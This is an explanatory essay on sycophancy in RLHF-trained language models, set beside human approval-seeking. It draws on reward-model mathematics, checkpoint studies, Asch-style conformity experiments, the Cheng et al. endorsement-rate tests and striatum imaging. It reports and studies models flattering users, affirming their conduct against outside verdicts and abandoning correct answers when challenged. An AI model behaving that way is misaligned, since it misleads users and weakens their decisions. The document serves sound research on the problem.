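# Approval-seeking in people and sycophancy in AI models trained on human approval

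## Two learners shaped by other people's approval

Approval-seeking is the tendency to speak and act so that others will think well of you. Psychologists have studied it in humans for decades. Around 2022, AI researchers began to describe something similar in language models, the programs behind chatbots. The models often repeated users' own views back to them, which researchers call sycophancy. People seek approval partly because they are born with brains that respond to how others feel about them, while developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers.

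Suppose a woman wants to leave her job and open a bakery. Her business plan puts the rent at half what landlords on that street ask, and at the real rent the bakery would lose money every month. She shows the plan to a friend and to a chatbot. The friend says it sounds exciting and that she would be brilliant at it, and the chatbot calls the plan thorough and well structured, but neither mentions the rent.

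### Names for the behaviour

If the friend noticed the rent and kept quiet, he was people-pleasing, which means doing what another person will like at some cost to his own judgement or interests. Conformity is broader and means bringing one's opinions or behaviour into line with other people's. *The neuroscience of social conformity* (Stallen and Sanfey, 2015) describes the two reasons for it that social psychologists distinguish. In informational conformity, people adopt others' view because they assume the others know more, as the friend would if he changed his mind after three bakers called the plan sound. In normative conformity, people go along to be liked and accepted, as the friend would if he changed what he said because the whole dinner table was cheering.

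People who seek status want standing in a group, either through prestige or through dominance. Approval matters mainly for prestige, which others grant freely out of liking or admiration, whereas dominance rests on fear.

Definitions of sycophancy in AI have widened over time. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for responses that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. That definition fits a chatbot that accepts a wrong rent figure, but it fits the compliments less well. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which means adopting someone's position, from praise, which means evaluating it favourably, and notes that a model can do either without the other. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) drops the requirement of factual error and defines sycophancy by whether affirming the user has crowded out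 independent judgement or needed correction. By that test warmth alone is not sycophantic, and the chatbot could have called the bakery a brave step and then asked about the rent.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to win approval by agreeing, flattering or validating when accuracy or good advice calls for a different response. In social sycophancy, the model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a false factual claim.

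### How ratings train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of human writing. The result, a base model, can continue a text but is poor at conversation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a base model receives the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model adds George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

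Developers next train the model to imitate examples of good answers to questions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used on the order of 10,000 examples for this step, most of them written by people.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, begins after that. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase its reward, which is a positive or negative number. No one can write a formula for a good answer, so developers collect comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second language model modified to take a prompt and an answer and output a single score. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this stage.

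The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the praising answer to the bakery plan scores 2 and an answer that brings up the rent scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. Fitting works backwards from the raters' choices. If they chose praise in 73 of 100 such pairs, the gap settles close to 1. The score doesn't show why they chose it. They may have admired the tone, or failed to check the rent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters tend to favour answers that match the user's premises, a reward model can learn a rule that agreement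 is good.

In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left unchecked, this process tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

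Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' answers differ. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference.

A toy case shows the effect of $\beta$. The model has only two possible answers, praise and the rent warning, and starts by giving each half the time. The solution to the formula then gives odds of $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1 in favor of praise. With $\beta$ at 1, the model praises 73% of the time, the same rate at which the raters prefer praise. This rises to 88% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. Lowering $\beta$ can therefore make the model praise almost every time, even though only a moderate majority of raters prefer praise and their opinions haven't changed.

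RLHF is now one part of a longer process that developers call post-training. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. Many add a stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, where the reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

### How a genome trains a brain

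A genome can build a brain that finds some things good and others bad, but it can't contain a rule about bakery plans, so the brain has to learn the rest. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes the brain as having a reward function with dozens of innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. These drives are responses built in by the genome that act as reward for the brain's lifetime learning. Byrnes thinks one of them makes it pleasant when people we value feel good about us, a hypothesis he calls Approval Reward.

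On this account, a child who compliments her grandmother's cooking enjoys seeing her grandmother beam, and so gives compliments more readily afterwards. After thirty years of this, she can praise a business plan without thinking. Stallen and Sanfey report that conformity researchers typically take a similar view, treating acceptance by the group as the reward and matching the group as the way to get it.

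Describing chatbots and brains in the same terms, such as "reward", makes them look more alike than the evidence supports. Developers can print out a chatbot's reward as a number, but researchers have to infer a brain's reward from behaviour and brain measurements, and the list of innate drives is a matter of theory. Still, the two arrangements are broadly similar.

| | A person | A language model trained with RLHF |
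|---|---|---|
| Who designed the signal | No one; natural selection shaped the drives | Developers, through their choice of raters, instructions and method |
| What the signal responds to | Bodily states and, if Byrnes is right, how others seem to feel about oneself | A predicted human preference for a written answer |
| How long learning lasts | A lifetime | A series of training runs; ordinary use leaves the weights as they are |
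| Whether the learner meets the same judge again | Often: family, friends, colleagues | Usually not; one prompt and one answer make up a whole episode |
| What else it wants | Food, rest, safety, money, other people's welfare | Nothing in the reward beyond the score, though other training stages may reward correct solutions |

In the bakery example, the row about meeting the same judge again may matter most. The friend will still be around when the first rent bill arrives, and she may ask him why he said nothing. Standard RLHF has no equivalent of that conversation because, as Lambert explains, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. Some developers do train on longer exchanges, but even these normally end well before a bakery would go out of business.

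### Inherited habits and hidden motives

The table leaves out pretraining. Before anyone rates its answers, a language model learns to continue a great deal of text in which people flatter, console and defer to one another. It may pick up their approval-seeking by imitation alone. Byrnes takes this view of today's chatbots, and he thinks much of their behaviour comes from copying humans.

Some developers publish intermediate versions of their models, called checkpoints, which lets researchers look for the point in training when sycophancy appears. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the prompt opened with somebody's claim about the answer. Such claims already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence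 than an unreliable source's. In another, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason. Base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base did.

Listening to professors looks like informational conformity, in which people treat others' views as evidence. Changing an answer because someone objects without giving a reason looks more like normative conformity, in which people go along to gain approval. The resemblance is loose, because even an unexplained objection is weak evidence of a mistake.

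In other measurements, the change appears earlier. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They wrote the model's first verdict on a short moral story themselves, then compared how often the model reversed it after the user disagreed and after the user made a neutral remark. In most lineages, the models yielded before post-training had begun. For OLMo-3 7B, an openly documented model, a contrary opinion raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining, and by 59 points only 2,000 training steps into the next stage, in which the developers had mixed in instruction-style text. In another model, Apertus v1 8B, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. The kind of training text therefore seems to matter a good deal, and a model can start yielding to users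 before its developers have trained it on any comparisons between responses.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, arguing that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three published tests of sycophancy on three model families. After supervised fine-tuning but before any preference training, the models were on average about as sycophantic as in their final form. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

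Raters may still have influenced these models indirectly, because a sizable part of the fine-tuning text came from leading commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The models were also small, at three to eight billion parameters. The chatbot's praise could plausibly be inherited from human writers, but no one has yet measured how much comes from them and how much from raters.

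The friend presents a different difficulty, because she would have heard the same sentence whatever his motive. His praise may have been strategic, if he hopes for a loan next month, or habitual, if he says the same about everyone's plans, or he may simply have wanted to see her happy. Stallen and Sanfey describe a related ambiguity in conformity. People sometimes express the group's view while privately keeping their own (compliance), and sometimes come to believe it, and their public behaviour can be identical.

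The same problem may arise in models. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text told the modes apart with 57.8% accuracy, while the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from its 14th layer onward. The researchers defined these modes themselves, and nothing shows that they correspond to strategy, habit and desire in a person. Still, the result suggests that counting flattering answers will miss differences in how a model produces them.

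### Momentary approval and endorsement

The woman enjoyed both conversations. Her pleasure is momentary approval, which is a person's immediate positive reaction to an answer or act, before its consequences or errors are known. Endorsement is the judgement the same person would make after reflecting on the relevant facts, which here include the rent. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who drew much the same contrast in 2021 when she described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of what follows.

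People can endorse advice that isn't blunt. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of the AI company Anthropic describes saying something hard to hear, without harshness, as a way of caring for the person. People may also still endorse the advice they got after a bad outcome, because a sound plan can fail.

Endorsement is a judgement that people often never give. The woman may never connect the bakery's losses with that evening. Asking her a year later would help, but her answer would still be a momentary reaction, better informed than the first, and a bad day could affect it. Training needs a signal that somebody can collect, and momentary approval is easy to collect in large amounts.

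Even so, people who start life liking approval sometimes become friends who would have mentioned the rent. Does how they change suggest a way to train language models to do what people would endorse, instead of what pleases them in the moment?

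## How far people and models bend: behavioural experiments

When a friend praises a woman's bakery plan, she has no way to know whether he means it. Experimenters can find out whether people are saying what they believe by asking a question whose answer everyone in the room can see. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch did this with lines drawn on cards.

### A minority of one

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards. One card showed a single line, and the other showed three lines, one of them the same length as the first. The students took turns calling out the number of the matching line. All but one of them were Asch's accomplices, who all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real participant sat next to last, so he heard almost everyone else answer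 before he spoke.

The task was easy. The wrong lines were off by at least three-quarters of an inch, and people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time. When the group answered wrongly, Asch's 123 participants did too on 36.8% of the rounds. About a quarter of them never gave in, while a few went along nearly every time. The group put no open pressure on anyone. Asch had told the accomplices not to argue with the participant, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers (*Studies of Independence and Conformity*, 1956).

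Asch then varied the group. One accomplice alone had little effect (3.6% errors), two had more (13.6%), and three had nearly as much as any larger number (31.8%). An ally made a bigger difference, as participants made only a quarter as many mistakes when one other person in the room gave the right answers. Even a dissenter who chose a worse line than the group's brought errors down to 9%. This result fits either reason for conforming, because the dissenter broke the agreement that had made the group convincing (informational) and the participant no longer had to stand out alone (normative).

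Participants who yielded to the group gave Asch different reasons. Some had quickly decided that the group must be right. Others suspected that the group was just following its first speaker, but went along anyway. Still others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they wanted to hide. All of them underestimated how often they had yielded.

### What a private answer shows

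Asch got better evidence by changing who would hear the answer. In one variation, each participant supposedly arrived late, which gave the experimenter an excuse to have him write his answers down instead of saying them aloud. The participant still heard the accomplices' answers before his turn. Errors fell to 12.5%. None of these participants followed the group when it chose the line furthest from the truth, which people in the public version had often done.

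Psychologists rely on this kind of comparison because both versions give the participant the same information: he sees the same lines and hears the same wrong answers. If he yields only because the others may be right, he has as much reason to write the wrong number as to say it. The versions differ in whether the others will learn that he disagrees. The extra errors in public, about 24 percentage points here, are therefore an estimate of how much he conforms for the sake of their good opinion. The errors he still makes on paper are a closer measure of what the group has persuaded him of. This reasoning assumes that informational influence normally brings private acceptance, a real change of opinion, as OpenTextBC's textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* puts it.

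The subtraction is rough because only 14 people wrote their answers, and Asch conceded that he couldn't establish the difference from the public version statistically. All but one also assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so some of the 12.5% may reflect a desire for the experimenter's approval instead of the group's.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate normative from informational pressure. Each of 101 New York University students judged one series of lines with the cards in view and another from memory. The group's answer was wrong in 24 rounds across the two series. Students who sat face to face with three accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons, believing that each answer lit a bulb on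 everyone's panel without showing who had given it. These students made an average of 5.92 errors.

Anonymity removed about a sixth of the errors, whereas writing answers down had removed about two-thirds in Asch's experiment. One likely reason is that Deutsch and Gerard's students thought the group was receiving their dissent without knowing whose it was, while Asch's group never received the written answers. Many of Deutsch and Gerard's students also didn't realise their answers were anonymous, so their experiment probably understates the effect of anonymity.

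A third version kept the partitions and offered theatre tickets to the teams that made the fewest mistakes. Errors doubled to an average of 12.47, just over half the rounds, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of the 15 students in this version mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the others, while nobody did in the version without teams. The extra errors could still be informational if teammates who want to win look more reliable, but Deutsch and Gerard reply that students in both versions could see that the others were able to judge correctly and were trying to do so.

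They also found that people were better protected from the group's influence when they first wrote down their own answer in a lasting form. Some of the students behind partitions wrote their answer before they saw anyone else's. Those who used a pad that they wiped clean after each round made 3.90 errors on average, and those who used ordinary paper, which nobody was going to collect, made 1.37. Deutsch and Gerard suspect that writing on paper made the students feel that others could see their answers. If so, the wish to look consistent would have worked against the wish to fit in.

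### When being right pays

The woman with the bakery plan will eventually see the rent bill. Asch tested whether expecting a check of that sort makes people candid, using 11 participants. The experimenter said that he would measure every line with a ruler at the end and show them which answers were wrong, and he demonstrated on the first card. They still went along with the group and erred on 36.7% of the rounds. The sample is small, and a mistake about a line does no harm, but the result counts against the idea that expecting a later check is enough by itself to make people candid.

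Paying people for correct answers reduced conformity somewhat. Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus. Each sat with five accomplices, who gave wrong answers on six of ten line comparisons. About half the participants, chosen at random, earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer on top of a fixed fee of 20 francs. They went along with the wrong answers 25% of the time, compared with 33% for the other participants. The 33% rate is close to what Asch found nearly seventy years earlier.

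Franzen and Mader point out that earlier studies of payment disagree, and they call the evidence inconclusive. In an experiment on eyewitness memory by Baron and colleagues, the chance of a $20 reward cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and raised it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson paid people to answer trivia questions with the most popular answer on display, and payment made them agree with it more often. Some of the samples were small, but the pattern is what one would expect if people conform for two separate reasons. A reward for accuracy gives them a reason to stop deferring when they can see the answer for themselves and to copy others when they can't.

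A friend with money in the bakery would have more reason to mention a rent figure he knew was wrong. But if he knew nothing about rents, the same stake might make him trust the people cheering at the table.

Franzen and Mader also asked their participants five political questions, such as whether trade unions in Switzerland should have more power. On that question, 72% of participants said yes after the accomplices had said yes, compared with 29% after the accomplices had said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. The questions were mild, people may have given them little thought, and every answer was public, so the experiment can't show how many participants had changed their minds.

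Participants' scores on a questionnaire measuring how much they wanted social approval did not predict how often they gave in, which fits poorly with the view that approval drives conformity. Among the women alone, wanting more approval was weakly linked to giving in more often. Franzen and Mader allow that their personality measures may have been too crude. It is also possible that nearly everyone wants approval enough to give in under those conditions, in which case differences between people would explain little.

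### Eleven models and the users they side with

A chatbot more often faces one person who would like to hear that he behaved well than a majority that is wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models give such people the answer they hope for. Four of the models, named in a 2025 preprint with the same title, are commercial (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash). The other seven, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, have weights that anyone can download. The tests ran from March to August 2025, so the rates are for models that are now more than a year old.

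The researchers began with 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a human answer. Nearly all the human answers came from the discussion site Reddit, usually the comment with the most votes, and 39 came from professional advice columnists. GPT-4o then acted as a judge and sorted each answer by whether it endorsed what the user had done or meant to do. From these labels the researchers calculated

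$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{answers endorsing the action}}{\text{answers endorsing the action}+\text{answers rejecting it}}$$

The human answers scored 39%, and the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher. The study's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, also appears to be a difference in percentage points, since one of the human baselines used to calculate it is zero.

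The formula ignores answers that take no clear side, so for a typical model the rate is based on only about 885 of the 3,027 questions. A model that nearly always hedged could therefore score high from a few endorsements. Cheng and colleagues recalculated the rate, counting the excluded answers in various ways, and found the same pattern each time.

The second test used a Reddit forum, r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster. In one, somebody had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. In the top comment, another user explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the poster and called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases when told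 to reply only with one of the forum's two verdicts, and in 56% when allowed to answer freely.

The 51% is less telling than it looks. The human rate is 0% only because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster, and a coin toss would also clear half of those posters. By itself, the average shows that the models were poor at predicting the forum's verdict, which could come from flattery or bad judgement. Testing them on posts where the forum had sided with the poster would help to separate the two explanations, since a flattering model would clear nearly all of those posters and a guessing model about half.

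A third set consisted of 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that took a side. This set had no human comparison, and the researchers gave the models single sentences cut from longer posts, without the surrounding context. Of the three sets, the advice questions provide the best evidence that models side with users more than other people do.

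### What flattery does to the person who hears it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply saying they were either in the right or in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second whether it was labelled as written by a person or an AI.

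In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot, GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for one group and as the opposite for the other. Participants in all three experiments then rated themselves and the adviser. The table gives the estimated effect of affirming replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on scales that ran up to 7.

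| Rating | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, label varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| The adviser is capable | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| The adviser has integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
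| I would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller, but not trivial, when people discussed their own lives, probably because they knew more about the quarrel than they could learn from any reply. In the live chat, affirming replies lowered willingness to make amends by about 10% and raised the wish to use the chatbot again by about 13%. In an exploratory analysis of the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirming ones.

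A warm tone made no difference to how right participants felt. Replies labelled as AI swayed their judgement as much as those labelled as human, though participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it. Few seemed to notice that the affirming chatbot was on their side. In the live chat, 7% of those who used it described it unprompted as objective or unbiased, almost the same share as for the disapproving chatbot (8%). The affirming chatbot may have swayed people because fewer than a tenth of its messages raised the other person's point of view.

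In Asch's experiments, one supporter was enough to help most people stick to what they saw. The affirming chatbot also made people in a quarrel firmer in their views, but they may have been wrong, whereas Asch's participants were right about the lines. Because support makes people firmer whether or not they are right, its value depends on whether the supporter has checked that they are.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral adviser. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants tended to read attempts at neutral replies as mild approval. The gaps in the table therefore combine the effects of flattery and scolding, and nobody can say how much each contributes. The disapproving chatbot wasn't an honest adviser either, because it was told to find fault whatever the user had done. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some of the participants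 who lost the urge to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

The ratings of quality and trust are also a clear example of momentary approval. People gave them minutes after the conversation, before seeing how the other person would react. The researchers did not ask again a month later, when people could have seen whether an apology had mended things. Ratings given then would have been closer to endorsement, and might have favoured the other chatbot.

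### Looking for a model's private answer

In all three of Cheng and colleagues' sets of test questions, the user is the person whose conduct the model is judging. The sets have no equivalent of Asch's written answers, or even of his participants judging alone. If a model excuses a user who left bags of litter in a tree, it may be deferring to the user, or it may just be lenient about litter and would give the park keeper the same verdict.

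Experiments with factual questions allow a closer comparison with Asch's. Yao and colleagues, whose checkpoints dropped correct answers when a user objected, could compare each model's first answer with its second. The first answer corresponds to the judgments Asch's participants made alone, since it shows what the model produces without pressure. It isn't equivalent to a private answer, though. To get one, researchers would have to show the model the same opinion, with the same claim to expertise, when the person it might please was absent.

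A researcher could come close by changing who asks. They could present a quarrel as the poster tells it, then present the same facts as the other party would tell them, and see whether the model finds whoever is asking not at fault. For a factual question, the prompt could attribute a wrong rent figure either to the user or to an absent stranger with the same qualifications. Both prompts would contain the same evidence, but only in the first might a correction disappoint the user. The difference between the two error rates would be a reasonable counterpart to Asch's 24-point difference.

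Telling a model that nobody will read its answer is a weaker test than having Asch's participants write their answers down. The participants had something to lose if the group heard them, and writing removed that risk. A model faces no such risk in an ordinary conversation, because its weights stay the same whatever the user thinks of the reply. If the model became blunter, that would suggest it had learned to write differently for different audiences. If it didn't, it might have disregarded what it was told, much as Asch's participants assumed that somebody would look at their papers.

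In the experiments on commitment, students who had written down an answer mostly kept to it when the group disagreed, whereas post-trained models often dropped correct answers they had already given. The pressure was not quite the same, since the user challenged the model's answer but the accomplices never mentioned the student's. Even so, having already given an answer seems to help people resist pressure more than it helps these models.

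In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard imagined a person who judges which of two lines is longer and then learns that a measuring instrument he trusts has given a different result. They wrote that he may well change his mind, but that one could hardly call the influence normative. The influence is harder to classify when a model changes its answer, because their definition of normative influence refers to the good feelings that come from meeting expectations. An experiment that varies the user but keeps the evidence fixed can show whether a model's answers follow the user's wishes, but not whether anything in the model resembles wanting to be liked.

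### Commenters are not friends

The human side of Cheng and colleagues' comparison also has a problem. Reddit commenters risk almost nothing by being blunt, while the friend in the bakery example could lose a friendship. The commenters are strangers to the person they criticise, and that person has asked the public for a verdict.

The comments in the study were not typical even of strangers. For each question the researchers used a single answer, usually the one with the most votes, and readers may vote for a sharp reply more readily than for a kind one. More than half of the advice questions came from r/LifeProTips, where people swap practical suggestions. Cheng and colleagues report that the results on the quarrels held up when they replaced Reddit's verdicts with those of paid online workers. This suggests that the results don't depend on standards peculiar to Reddit, but the workers were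 strangers too, so it doesn't show how friends would differ.

In terms of Asch's design, the study compares a model answering the user directly with people answering from a distance. If people flatter their friends much as they give way to a group, some of the 48-point gap on advice questions would disappear once the humans had to answer face to face, though how much is unknown. The commenters have no stake in the quarrel, so their verdict is still a fair, if imperfect, guide to what an outsider would think of the user's conduct, and a model that says the man with the rubbish was not at fault departs from that verdict.

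A baseline for approval-seeking would need to measure how people respond to their friends. Researchers could ask people to respond to a friend's plan twice, once to the friend and once in confidence. They could also give a model the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as somebody else's. This would provide a public answer and something close to a private one from both the people and the model. People might endorse friends' plans to their faces about as often as chatbots endorse users' plans.

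## Inside the learner: brain imaging and model activations

The friend who praised the bakery plan may have enjoyed seeing the woman smile, or he may only have copied the other people at the table. His behavior would look the same either way. Neuroscientists have tried to tell the two apart by measuring brain activity, and AI researchers have tried something similar with the numbers a language model computes while it answers.

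Most of the brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough guide to which parts of the brain are active. They focus especially on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds when people receive rewards such as money. If the striatum also responds to approval, approval may be a reward too.

### Praise, songs and attractive faces

In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), Izuma, Saito and Sadato scanned 19 people in experiments that rewarded them with money or a good reputation. Gaining a good reputation activated the striatum, including areas that money also activated. The researchers took this as support for the idea of a "common neural currency", in which the brain values very different rewards on one scale.

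In *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) applied the idea to conformity. People in a scanner rated the attractiveness of women's faces. After each rating, they saw what was supposedly the average rating given by European students. When they rated the same faces again after the scan, their ratings had moved towards the group's.

When people disagreed with the group, activity rose in the rostral cingulate zone, a region near the middle of the frontal lobes that responds to conflict, and fell in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral (lower) striatum. The stronger these signals were, the more likely people were to change their rating later. People with a stronger signal in the ventral striatum also conformed more overall.

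Klucharev and colleagues interpreted the signals as prediction errors. In reinforcement learning, a prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it expected, and the learner uses it to update its estimate:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward, $r$ is the reward received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose a woman expects a reward of 1 for rating a face highly, because others usually agree with her. This time they disagree, so the reward is 0. The error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, her estimate falls to 0.9, and she becomes slightly less likely to rate the face so highly again. In a press release that Medical Xpress published as *Brain mechanisms of social conformity* (2009), Klucharev called being too different from others "probably the most fundamental social mistake".

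In a follow-up experiment that Stallen and Sanfey describe, his group used magnetic pulses to briefly reduce activity in the medial frontal cortex, and people then adjusted their ratings less. The region therefore seems to help produce conformity, not just correlate with it. But it also helps people adjust after mistakes unrelated to anyone's opinion, so the experiment doesn't show that disagreement felt like losing a reward.

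Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010), in *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, asked 28 adults to each list 20 songs they would like to own. In the scanner, participants repeatedly chose between one of these songs and an unfamiliar one, and saw which song each of two "expert" reviewers preferred. Each time, they then received a token for one of the two songs at random, knowing that the researchers would buy them the ten songs with the most tokens.

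The ventral striatum responded more when people got a token for the song they preferred, and part of the same area responded more when both expert reviewers shared their preference. But for the group as a whole, the reviewers' opinions didn't change how strongly the striatum responded to receiving a song. An effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for how far each person's own ratings had shifted with the reviews.

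Even that effect has two possible explanations. People might value a song more because owning it would win them approval (the normative reason for conforming) or because the experts' preference suggests that it sounds good (the informational reason). Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues leave open which one explains the effect.

### What an active striatum can't settle

All three studies rely on reverse inference, which means concluding that someone is in a particular mental state because a particular part of the brain is active. How far the conclusion holds depends on what else activates that part. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

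$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{active})=\frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{reward})\,P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{active}\mid\text{reward})\,P(\text{reward})+P(\text{active}\mid\text{no reward})\,P(\text{no reward})}$$

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of tasks involve reward and the striatum responds in 80% of those. If it also responds in 10% of tasks without reward, a response raises the probability that a task involves reward from 50% to 89%. If it responds in 40% of tasks without reward, the probability rises only to 67%.

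The ventral striatum responds to more than reward. Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, list unpleasant and novel stimuli, and cite studies in which its activity increased when people imitated simple body movements. The imitation findings make it especially hard to interpret this activity as reward when people conform, because imitation is a rival explanation of conformity.

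Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues had noticed a version of the problem in seven of their participants, who came to like songs less the more the reviewers liked them. Yet the striatum in these participants also responded when the reviewers agreed with them. They may have enjoyed the agreement without acting on it, or the signal may have reflected how much the songs and reviewers stood out to them and had little to do with pleasure.

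The NOMIS Foundation's *Brain activity differentiates between types of social influence* summarises a different experiment, in which participants played a game with partners they believed were either humans or computers. Participants conformed more when they were unsure of their own answers, whether they thought the partner was a human or a computer. They also conformed more to partners who had conformed to them, but only if they believed those partners were human. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex tracked both effects, so researchers could not tell from activity there alone why someone was conforming, but they could by comparing how people behaved with human and computer partners.

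Evidence that praise and money share a neural code is also mixed. Wake and Izuma (2017) claimed that they do in the title of their paper, *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*. Four years later, Izuma co-wrote a study with Levorsen and others that tested the reinforcement-learning account of conformity. Mauter and Liljeholm cite that study as a failure to find a signal common to social and ordinary rewards. Both findings could be correct if people find praise rewarding but get no reward from merely agreeing with strangers.

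That distinction matters because nobody in the face experiment approved or disapproved of the participant. The European students appeared to her only as a number on a screen, and they would never learn how she had rated anyone. Izuma, Saito and Sadato gave their participants a good reputation, which is much closer to what the friend could gain by praising the plan.

### A signal that didn't predict who would conform

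The link between the brain signals and later conformity has proved hard to replicate. Overgaauw, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits*, used Klucharev's design with 42 women, who rated how trustworthy 120 faces looked. As before, the nucleus accumbens was less active when the group disagreed than when it agreed, though only on the right side. The rostral cingulate zone didn't respond to disagreement. Neither signal was stronger when a woman later moved towards the group. Overgaauw and colleagues cite three studies using electrical recordings from the scalp that also found error signals but no connection with conforming.

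They also dealt with a statistical problem in this kind of experiment. When people rate something twice, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle the second time, so a face that gets a very low rating will probably get a higher one later, whether or not anybody else has rated it. Experimenters usually can't invent a group rating below the bottom of the scale, so low ratings tend to be paired with higher group ratings, and the drift looks like conformity. In a study by Zaki and colleagues, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Following the Crowd* describes, the invented peer ratings were disproportionately high for faces that the 14 participants had found particularly unattractive.

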